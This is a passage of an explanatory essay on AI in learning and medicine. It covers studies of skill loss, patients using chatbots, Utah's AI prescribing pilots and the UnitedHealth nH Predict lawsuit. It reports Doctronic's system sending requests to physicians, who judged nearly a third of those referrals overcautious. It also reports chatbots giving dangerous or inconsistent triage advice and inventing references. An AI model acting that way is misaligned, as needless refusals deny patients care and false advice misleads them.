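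Experiments on learning have an advantage over the colonoscopy studies because researchers can randomly assign people to learn with or without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant, GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

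The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work. The developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which the researchers think is how they learned.

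How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Anthropic watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they used it. Four people who let the AI write everything finished fastest and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI, and took less than three minutes longer than the first four. But people chose their own way of working, so those who asked good questions may already have been better learners. The quiz also came minutes after the task, so it didn't measure what people remembered a month later.

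*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) directly compared ways of working with AI. Nearly a thousand high school pupils in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, with a tutor version that gave hints but withheld the answers, or without AI. During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The tutor largely avoided this harm, but its advantage in practice did not lead to better exam results.

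A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that both tools were working. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, pupils who used AI, including high achievers, also overestimated how much they had learned.

These results may seem to conflict with those of Orzeszko's trainees, who did better after learning with AI. I think the most plausible explanation is that the AI gave a different kind of help. A box around a polyp shows trainees something they were looking for and may have missed, but they still have to steer the camera, judge the polyp and remove it. Learners who are given working code or an answer to copy don't have to attempt the task themselves. However, no experiment has compared the two kinds of help in the same group of learners.

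### The next generation of mathematicians

Mathematics has no measure of skill comparable to the adenoma detection rate, so the evidence on young mathematicians is mostly self-reported. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs between September 17 and October 8, 2026. About 70% said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts.

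The three researchers, all at MIT, call the survey an informal temperature check. They sent it through department email lists and it spread by word of mouth, so people worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. The survey can't show how many young mathematicians are losing skill, but in the written answers, respondents describe how that could happen.

One respondent sometimes asks AI to break down an argument in a paper instead of working through it themselves, and finds it harder to do the work each time they skip it. Another gets stuck less often because AI always has suggestions, but has missed obvious ideas that it didn't suggest. "If you're given 5 ideas, it's hard to keep looking for a 6th," this person wrote. A third compared reading an AI's proof to crossing a bridge between two peaks without touching the rock in the valley below.

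Some of the pressure comes from other people. One student's advisor expects heavy use of AI, which leaves less time to learn slowly. Another avoids AI to protect their development, and sees students who use it publish more. A third got their first paper by doing tedious calculations for an older student, who became a mentor. AI could now do those calculations in minutes, but this respondent wants supervisors to keep giving such problems to students.

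Bainbridge's argument applies to mathematics as a profession. Small problems never produced very valuable results, but students learned from them how to tackle large ones. The people who can now referee AI proofs, or notice that a formal statement is subtly wrong, learned by doing work that AI has started to take over.

Other respondents were more positive. One said they understand papers much faster because most questions no longer have to wait for a meeting with an advisor, and another said AI had found errors in their writing. One compared AI to calculators, which they said never stopped people who wanted to learn. *Use of AI in mathematical research* (Etingof, 2026), an MIT mathematician's guide for beginners, advises making the most of AI "in order to know more mathematics", but warns that using it in research can be very counterproductive.

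### What might preserve skill

The most obvious remedy is to practise without AI, and Spadaccini and colleagues suggest that hospitals investigate regular sessions with it switched off. The Polish study gives this idea little support, because its doctors already worked without AI in about half of their procedures. Either that much unaided work failed to prevent a loss of skill, or there was no loss and the study gives no reason to think such sessions are necessary. The pilot studies give somewhat better support, since pilots who had recently flown by hand had better control, but pilots who enjoy flying by hand and are good at it may also do it more often.

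Practising without AI also puts patients at risk. If AI raises detection by eight percentage points, as in the pooled trials, 1,000 colonoscopies without it would miss adenomas in about 80 more patients. In Poland, whether patients got AI depended on the date of their colonoscopy, and the ethics committee had waived consent. Doctors could practise on recorded colonoscopies instead, which would put no patient at risk, although none of these studies tested that.

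A second remedy is for people to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Sánchez recommends that doctors form their own hypotheses first, but presents this as a proposal, and nobody has tested its effect on skill. There is better evidence that it reduces automation bias. In 2021 Zana Buçinca of Harvard University and colleagues asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. People accepted wrong suggestions less often when the design forced them to think, for example by making them decide before they saw the advice. They liked the most effective designs least, and the experiment did not measure whether anyone kept or gained a skill.

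A doctor can easily judge a mammogram before seeing the AI's output, but in colonoscopy the AI's boxes appear on live video. Spadaccini and colleagues describe a trial in which the endoscopist worked without seeing the AI, while a second person watched its output and could point out what the endoscopist had missed. The AI added only 1.1 percentage points to the detection rate, perhaps partly because doctors look harder when they know someone is watching. An arrangement like this would keep the doctor in practice, give the patient the benefit of the AI and let the hospital see how well the doctor does alone. However, few hospitals would do it routinely because it needs a second person in the room.

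The remaining option is to test endoscopists regularly without AI, which would at least reveal a loss of skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that records of AI use show how people apply the skills they have, but show much less about whether they are gaining new ones. Budzyń and colleagues could look for a fall in unaided performance only because the Polish trial kept switching the AI off, and a hospital that always leaves it on would have no unaided results to compare.

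Live colonoscopies are a poor test of a single doctor, though. Over 100 unaided procedures, a doctor whose true detection rate is 28% could easily score between 19% and 37%, so a six-point fall would be hard to distinguish from chance. A fixed set of recorded cases with known answers would work better, because every case would contain a polyp and every doctor would see the same ones.

Competitive programming already has tests of this kind, in major contests that ban AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice website that does not enforce any limit on AI, from 2018 to 2025. Users who more strongly showed a style of practice that may reflect AI use improved more slowly, but only if they had not qualified for the contests. That is consistent with the contests selecting people who use AI to practise more and leaving out people who use it to practise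 less. But the data are observational, and a test that selects skilled people doesn't necessarily make anyone more skilled.

Young mathematicians need a test like this for their own sake. One respondent to the MIT survey asked how hiring committees will know whether young mathematicians are any good if an AI can reproduce their papers. Another suggested that journals should require authors to submit a video lecture explaining their paper. This is close to Tao's rule that authors should be able to give a clear talk on what they publish. A lecture would show whether the author understands the proof, but not whether they could have found one.

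## Patients who use chatbots, and Utah's AI prescriber

Doctors can use their medical training to judge an AI system's advice, though they often accept bad advice anyway. Patients who describe their symptoms to a chatbot have to judge its answer without that training. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well patients do this.

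The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten written scenarios, with causes ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use their usual source at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each of the four groups produced 600 answers.

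When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. People without a chatbot chose the right action about as often as chatbot users and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

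### Where the conversations broke down

In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, apparently because people had not given them enough information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out important information, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. A doctor would have asked for the missing information, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

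People then left about half of the correct suggestions they received out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions people listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

The models also made mistakes. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and then Australia's emergency number.

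The team collected these data between August and October 2024, and current models are much stronger. But the 2024 models already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, so newer ones have little room to improve there and could help people more by asking better questions and making a clear recommendation. Bean and colleagues are unsure whether higher scores on medical tests will lead to better results for real users. In their data, models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition while the people using them scored below 20%.

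Simulated patients were not a good substitute for real ones either. When the researchers had GPT-4o play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but how well it did on a scenario did not predict how well real people would do. Finding out whether a newer chatbot helps the public therefore requires testing it with members of the public.

The participants were not ill and worked from a written description. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a paragraph can convey, but may also be frightened or in pain.

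### What a patient can check

*Applications and Concerns of ChatGPT and Other Conversational Large Language Models*, a review of studies of earlier models, found that they could invent a reference to support a false claim. A patient can catch an invented reference by looking up its title, but this won't show whether a real source supports the claim.

Patients can also check advice against their symptoms. They will notice if a chatbot has assumed a fever they don't have, but they are less likely to notice details they left out. Someone with a bleed around the brain might describe a terrible headache without mentioning that it began within seconds, the detail that would alarm a doctor. One participant in the Oxford-led study held back a symptom to see whether the condition the model suggested would account for it, which is a clever but partial check.

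A second opinion is most useful when it differs from the first. If the two people with similar headaches had compared answers, both would have known that something was wrong. Agreement between two chatbots is weaker evidence, because they may have been trained on similar text and were given the same incomplete description. A pharmacist or nurse who asks their own questions is a better check than a second chatbot.

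Getting better doesn't show that the advice was right, because many common illnesses clear up without treatment.

Some evidence suggests that fluent wording makes advice harder to judge, but it is thin. *Unveiling the Potential of Large Language Models in Transforming Chronic Disease Management*, another review, reports consistently high readability ratings for chatbot answers, from 67% to 98%. It also describes missing answers, contradictory answers and citations of nonexistent sources. An answer can therefore be easy to read but unreliable, though readability ratings don't measure how much people trust the answers. Bean and colleagues noticed two people who seemed to treat the model as human, one of whom explained a choice by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident". But people also dropped many correct suggestions, so excessive trust can't be the only problem.

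### Acne prescriptions without a visit

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began offering acne prescriptions in Utah through an app, Nolla Derm, without a doctor's visit. Normally only doctors, some nurse practitioners and physician assistants may prescribe. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates a profession can agree to waive a rule for one company for a limited time, and they did so for Nolla for a year.

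A user must be at least 18. The Pulse of NH's *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the process, which takes 10 to 15 minutes. The user proves their identity, gives consent, fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. The app scores the acne and picks a treatment from a list of eight creams, gels and other topical drugs, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). The app may not prescribe pills, and rules called hard stops require it to turn away or refer anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding, has severe acne, or has a condition that makes the drugs unsafe.

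This design deals with both breakdowns that Bean and colleagues found. The app asks set questions, so patients don't have to guess what is relevant, and it chooses the treatment, so they don't have to pick from several suggestions.

Doctors check the app's work in three stages, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. For roughly the next 400, the app issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews all of them afterwards, at least weekly. After that, physicians check at least 10% of prescriptions each month, along with every reported side effect. Some reports, including ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), instead describe daily reviews followed by a weekly sample.

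Before each move to lighter review, the app must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time, miss no hard stops and cause no serious harm. The state must also approve each move in writing.

### What a clean record shows

If the physicians find no serious error in the first 100 prescriptions, that would be weak evidence against an error rate of 1%. The chance that n prescriptions in a row contain no serious error is (1 − p)^n, where p is the true rate of such errors. A run of 100 would therefore contain none 37% of the time if the rate were 1%, and less than 1% of the time if it were 5%.

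Statisticians often set the upper limit at the rate, p, that would give a clean run of n cases only a 5% chance. At that rate, (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

The table shows how this rule applies to Nolla and to Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions in another Utah pilot. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, clinicians review Legion's first 250 requests in advance and the next 1,000 afterwards.

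| Reviewed cases, all without a serious error | Stage completed | Upper limit on the error rate | Errors per 10,000 patients at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nolla, first | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | Legion, first | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 | Nolla, second | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,250 | Legion, second | 0.24% | 24 |

The true rates could be far lower. The table shows only what a clean record would rule out.

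Nolla's target of 95% agreement is looser, because it allows five disagreements in 100 cases. An app with that result could have a true disagreement rate of about 10%. An app that physicians disagreed with 8% of the time would pass a 100-case test about 18% of the time. Many disagreements will be harmless, such as a physician preferring a different cream.

The ban on missed hard stops sounds stricter, but only patients whom the app should turn away can test it. If there were five of them among the first 100 and the app caught all five, it could still be missing up to 45% of such patients. (For numbers this small, 3/n is too rough, so that figure comes from solving the equation exactly.)

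### What the checks miss

Monthly samples often miss rare errors. Suppose the app writes 1,000 prescriptions a month, physicians check 100 of them, and one prescription in 1,000 contains a serious error. After a year, about 12 patients would have received a wrong prescription, and there would be about a 30% chance that physicians had checked none of those 12. Physicians must also review every side effect, but this helps only when somebody notices and reports the harm.

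Some harms also don't show up when reviewers check prescriptions one at a time, even if they approve each one correctly. Clindamycin, one of the drugs on the list, is an antibiotic, and wide use of antibiotics encourages resistant bacteria.

Physicians who review the app's choices can make the same mistakes as the app, so their agreement doesn't prove it right. If a patient doesn't mention that she is pregnant, or the photographs make another skin condition look like acne, a physician who works from the same file may be misled too. A physician who sees the app's choice first may also be swayed by it, as radiologists were by wrong ratings. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes weekly check-ins, which are a better test in one respect because they show whether the patient's skin is improving.

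Results from Utah's first AI prescribing pilot show why it matters to check medical AI in live use. Since around the start of 2026, Doctronic's AI system has handled requests to renew prescriptions that doctors had already written. Doctronic had told regulators that its AI matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months of live use, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. The system also referred 28% of all requests to physicians, who judged nearly a third of those referrals overcautious.

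The 99.2% and the 91% measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't prove that the system did worse than promised. But it is a reason not to rely heavily on Nolla's own figures, which are more than 96% agreement with clinicians and over 10,000 cases tested before launch.

There also have to be enough cases for each kind of drug. Doctronic could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. Its list had about 190 drugs, so there might have been little more than one case per drug. Utah has since changed the agreement to require 250 in each group of medications.

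### The case for the pilot

In KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*, Nolla says the average wait to see a dermatologist in Utah is 61 days, 11 counties have no dermatologist, and only about 10% of the estimated 100,000 residents with active acne ever see one. The app costs about $5 a month, plus about $50 a month for custom-mixed medicine, while a typical dermatology visit costs $150 to $300. Without the app, many users would likely get no prescription.

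The drugs are also fairly safe. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and shops already sell some of the drugs without a prescription. Patients can message a physician through the app at no extra cost. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, argues that dermatologists who see fewer routine acne cases will have more time for melanoma.

These are good reasons to run a trial, but the trial may not show whether patients benefit. The conditions for moving to lighter review concern safety and agreement with physicians, and none involves comparing users with similar people who didn't use the app. After about three months of the Doctronic pilot, the state reported no serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

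### The objections of medical bodies

The strongest protest came before Nolla's launch, when the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on April 20, 2026, to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because a doctor must check for side effects and new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. Without these checks, it argued, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for years. At a meeting in March, the board's chair, Alan Smith, had said he was "very afraid that nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

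The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. They wrote that in later phases clinicians would review renewals soon after the AI issued them, and then only a random sample. That answered the immediate safety concern, but in those phases a physician would see a wrongly approved renewal only after the AI had issued it, or not at all.

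The board gained some influence. It set up a working group that meets regularly with the state's AI office, and the state removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from Doctronic's list. Nolla was the first company to meet the board before approval, and a physician the board chose oversees the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, objects to Nolla's pilot too. He argues that an AI system practising medicine on its own should meet the same high standards as a human, and doubts that it can. Agreement with physicians in 95% of cases is a much narrower test than the one doctors must pass to get a licence, though the app also does much less than a doctor.

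Responsibility for errors is less clear. A physician's name appears on every prescription, including those no physician has read, which could be up to 90% of them by the third stage. Patients can still sue for malpractice, and the company must carry insurance or insure itself, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. But the state can waive only its own rules, not federal ones, and Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether the app is a medical device that needs review by the US Food and Drug Administration.

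Medical critics also worry about how these systems will change and expand. Michelle Mello of Stanford University, writing about Doctronic, warned of "scope creep", in which a company substantially changes a system after approval without facing the same scrutiny. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) reports that Whyte fears AI prescribing will lead to AI systems ordering diagnostic tests. Nolla is exploring birth control prescriptions, and Fadul hopes the acne service will eventually treat patients from the age of 13.

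The state's AI office says it requires more evidence as the risk rises, and 3/n can be used to estimate how much more. An error rate of 0.6% may be tolerable when an error usually causes sore skin. But some contraceptive pills can cause blood clots, so regulators might want to rule out a rate of serious prescribing errors above one in 10,000 patients. That would take about 30,000 reviewed cases with no such errors.

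## Insurance denials and the legal right to an explanation

An older American whose insurer stops paying for a nursing home may never learn that software played a part in the decision. The best-documented dispute of this kind is Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, a lawsuit that patients and their families filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They claim that UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, let a program called nH Predict decide when to end elderly patients' rehabilitation coverage. UnitedHealth denies this, and no court has yet decided who is right.

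### What nH Predict estimates

The plaintiffs had Medicare Advantage plans, in which a private insurer provides the benefits of Medicare, the federal programme for older people. After a hospital stay, such a plan may pay for a skilled nursing facility, where patients get daily nursing or therapy. Traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 per skilled nursing facility stay in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. The plan has to pay only while the patient needs daily skilled care that can't practically be provided elsewhere, so someone has to judge when that need ends.

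nH Predict comes from naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought in 2020. The plaintiffs describe it as comparing a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company lists what the tool estimates: how much function the patient will regain, how much therapy and help at home they will need, how likely they are to return to hospital, where similar patients went afterwards, and how long the stay will last.

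Similar patients did not necessarily stay as long as they needed to. Some may have left because their cover ran out, and a model trained on their records would learn those shorter stays as normal. The program that used patients' future costs as a stand-in for illness had a similar flaw.

### What the plaintiffs allege and what UnitedHealth answers

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. Both sides in the lawsuit agree that UnitedHealth covered his nursing care from July 1 to July 20, that he appealed when coverage ended, and that the insurer did not pay for his care after that. The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that he had been in physical therapy for only two and a half weeks, that his therapist's notes recorded weakness and reduced movement, and that the insurer never reviewed those notes. It also alleges that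 his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died in July 2023. UnitedHealth denies that it ignored his records.

The plaintiffs' main allegation about the tool is that naviHealth told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the length nH Predict had projected, and disciplined or dismissed those who did not. The allegation draws on a 2023 investigation by the news site STAT. One per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours, so such a target makes sense only as an average over many patients. It would still put pressure on individual decisions, because staff would have to offset any stay that ran over the prediction with others that ended sooner.

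UnitedHealth says nH Predict helps staff plan a patient's discharge. According to the company, about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, may approve care but not refuse it. If a coordinator can't tell whether a patient still qualifies, one of about 122 physicians reviews the case and decides without relying on the tool. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth Group denied the 1% target and denied punishing staff who departed from the predictions.

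Even by the company's account, the tool helps coordinators set the date for reviewing whether a stay should continue, though the company says the coordinators make the final choice. An early date gives the insurer an earlier chance to stop paying, even if the physician who reviews the case never sees the prediction.

### Where the case stands

In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven claims at the first stage because federal Medicare law overrides state law on how these plans operate. Two contract claims survived. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions on the health care services you receive", and the court can consider whether the company kept that promise. It will not decide whether nH Predict is accurate or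 whether Lokken needed more therapy.

The judge also let the plaintiffs sue without finishing Medicare's appeals process. He relied on their allegations that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that got close to the final level so that none could reach a court. A judge must accept such allegations as true at that stage, but UnitedHealth denies both.

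In March 2026, magistrate judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to do, whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions, and how the company's internal AI Review Board oversaw it (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The company may withhold the source code, data, rules and medical guidelines behind the tool. Elkins did not rule on whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to decide coverage. She cited a Senate staff report that found the company's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after naviHealth and its tool arrived in 2019. That timing is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, which could have contributed to the increase.

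The plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026, to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone in their position. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027, under the schedule that Elkins set in May (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar suit, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

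### What it takes to contest a denial

People can't object to a machine's part in a decision unless they know it had one. The denial letter Lokken received, as the plaintiffs quote it, stated that more days were "not medically necessary" and that there was a safe discharge plan, which would not lead a family to ask about a prediction. People who do find out then need the reasons for the prediction. The plaintiffs allege that naviHealth staff refused requests for nH Predict reports by calling them proprietary, which UnitedHealth denies. The company confirms that a member whose nursing cover is ending gets a short notice, and gets the detailed explanation only after appealing, so patients have to decide whether to object before seeing the full case against them. California Insider's *Medicare Advantage Denials Hit Six-Year High* reports that, since January 1, 2026, insurers have had to give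 specific reasons when they refuse to authorise care.

Patients also need their own evidence, and it helps to have someone with medical training. The plaintiffs describe how Darlene Buckner, who was recovering from heart surgery, won an appeal in a day after a hospital case worker filed it for her. Frank Perry's wife, a physician, called the insurer to dispute a refusal, and it eventually agreed to pay for a rehabilitation hospital. A patient without a case worker or a doctor in the family can ask the therapist for notes, as Lokken's family could, but may not know which facts meet Medicare's test.

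Time is often what patients lack most. Surgeons had immobilised Glennette Kell's leg with a metal frame when, in September 2023, she allegedly got two days' notice that her cover would end. UnitedHealth sent a second denial on September 26, and the next day an independent reviewer reversed the first. After a third denial on October 5, the same reviewer sided with the insurer. Kell paid about $10,000 to stay. The highest level of appeal can take years, and lawsuits are no faster. Three people who were plaintiffs in April 2024 had died by September 2026, and their estates have taken over their claims.

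The last requirement is a reviewer who can overrule the decision. Medicare's independent reviewers can restore one patient's cover, but they can't order an insurer to change how it uses a tool. Even when a fault affects thousands of people, they can only deal with it one case at a time.

Few people get as far as a reviewer, though more do than the plaintiffs suggest. The plaintiffs say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, but that figure comes from a study of a different market, the private plans sold under the Affordable Care Act. They also say nH Predict has a 90% error rate, based on the share of denials that insurers or judges reversed. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), has better figures. It covers refusals by 19 insurers in June 2024 to authorise admission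 to a nursing facility. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* gives figures for all kinds of care, and the AHA, the hospitals' trade association, gives figures for two kinds of hospital.

| Medicare Advantage requests, 2024 | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All care (KFF) | 11.5% | 80.7%, in part or in full |
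| Admission to a skilled nursing facility (HHS OIG) | 18% | 95% |
| The same, where naviHealth had refused (HHS OIG) | Not given | 97% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation (AHA) | Not given | 43% |
| Long-term care hospital (AHA) | Not given | 36% |

The insurers refused 12% of the nursing-facility requests. Of every 1,000 requests, they refused 120. People appealed about 22 of those refusals, and the insurers reversed about 21. Nobody contested the other 98. If those 98 were like the ones people appealed, about 93 of them would also have been reversed. The true number is probably lower, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. A reversal also doesn't prove that the first decision was careless. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) notes that the original request may have lacked the right documents. It also reports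 the inspector general's suggestion that insurers may reverse refusals because any they uphold go automatically to an independent reviewer. If so, that would be a good reason to extend the rule to Medicaid and Affordable Care Act plans, which have no automatic outside review and reverse fewer denials.

None of these figures measures the accuracy of nH Predict. They cover admissions, whereas the tool was allegedly used mostly to end stays. UnitedHealth says that coordinators stopped using it for admission requests in May 2023, a year before the inspector general's data, and that it has never used the tool for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term hospitals. naviHealth refused 68% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation and 73% of requests for long-term hospitals, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. If UnitedHealth is right about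 where it used the tool, nH Predict played no part in some of the company's highest refusal rates.

### The European right to an explanation

European law gives people a right to some of what the Lokken plaintiffs had to sue for. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, people have the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions are for contracts, consent and specific laws. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people ask whether such a decision was made and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved".

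The word "solely" could make these rights easy to avoid, since a company could have an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. If a European insurer used a tool like nH Predict, the question would be how strongly its physicians drew on the prediction, which is what the two sides in the Minnesota case disagree about.

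In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), usually called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU considered what a meaningful explanation contains. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing too weak. An Austrian court ruled that the agency had not given her meaningful information, and a dispute over enforcing that ruling reached the CJEU.

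The CJEU held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result, concisely and in a form the person can understand. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not use either. According to the CJEU's press release, the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the outcome.

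A company can't refuse to explain a decision just by claiming that the explanation would reveal a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes these proceedings as closed. Elkins reached a similar compromise in Minnesota, where the plaintiffs will see how nH Predict works but not its code. A European customer, however, can ask for an explanation without first filing a lawsuit.

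Suppose a European insurer ended a man's rehabilitation after a program predicted that he would need 17 days. In the style the judges suggested, the insurer might tell him that the program would have predicted 30 days if his file had recorded that he couldn't stand without help. If he can't stand without help, he knows what to correct. The insurer could produce this explanation by changing one entry and running the program again, even if nobody understands how the program combines the entries, so the right is workable for opaque systems. But the explanation doesn't show whether either prediction is accurate, and the program can still make a bad prediction from a correct file.

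The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that would also cover decisions in which a human made the final choice. Under Article 86, a person may ask an organisation that based a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. The decision must seriously affect the person in a way they think harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These include deciding, on behalf of a public authority, who is eligible for healthcare services, and setting the price of private health insurance, but the list does not mention private insurers' decisions on individual claims. Article 86 also gives no right to have the decision reconsidered.

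It is also unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, until December 2, 2027 for the Annex III uses. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2, 2026, as originally planned. However, the postponed chapter contains the rules that define a high-risk system and the duty to tell people that such a system helped decide their case. A person who relied on Article 86 today would probably face an argument about whether any system yet counts as high-risk, assuming they had found out that one was involved.

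### Software whose advice a clinician can check

US law gives patients no general right to an explanation, but it has a rule about explanations for clinicians that helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must work from medical information and must not analyse medical images or signals, which rules out mammography systems. It must also support a professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease, and let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when making decisions about a patient.

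The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. It recommends that developers meet the independent-review condition by stating in plain language what the software is for, which patients it suits and what information it needs. It also recommends that they summarise the software's logic and methods, the data behind it and its test results, and point out anything missing or unusual in the patient's information. Urgent decisions are a problem under the guidance because a clinician who has to act at once has no time for an independent review. By that reasoning, an alarm for sepsis would normally need FDA review. The new version is more lenient in other ways. For example, the agency no longer plans to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. More products can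 therefore avoid FDA review, which makes the definition of independent review more important.

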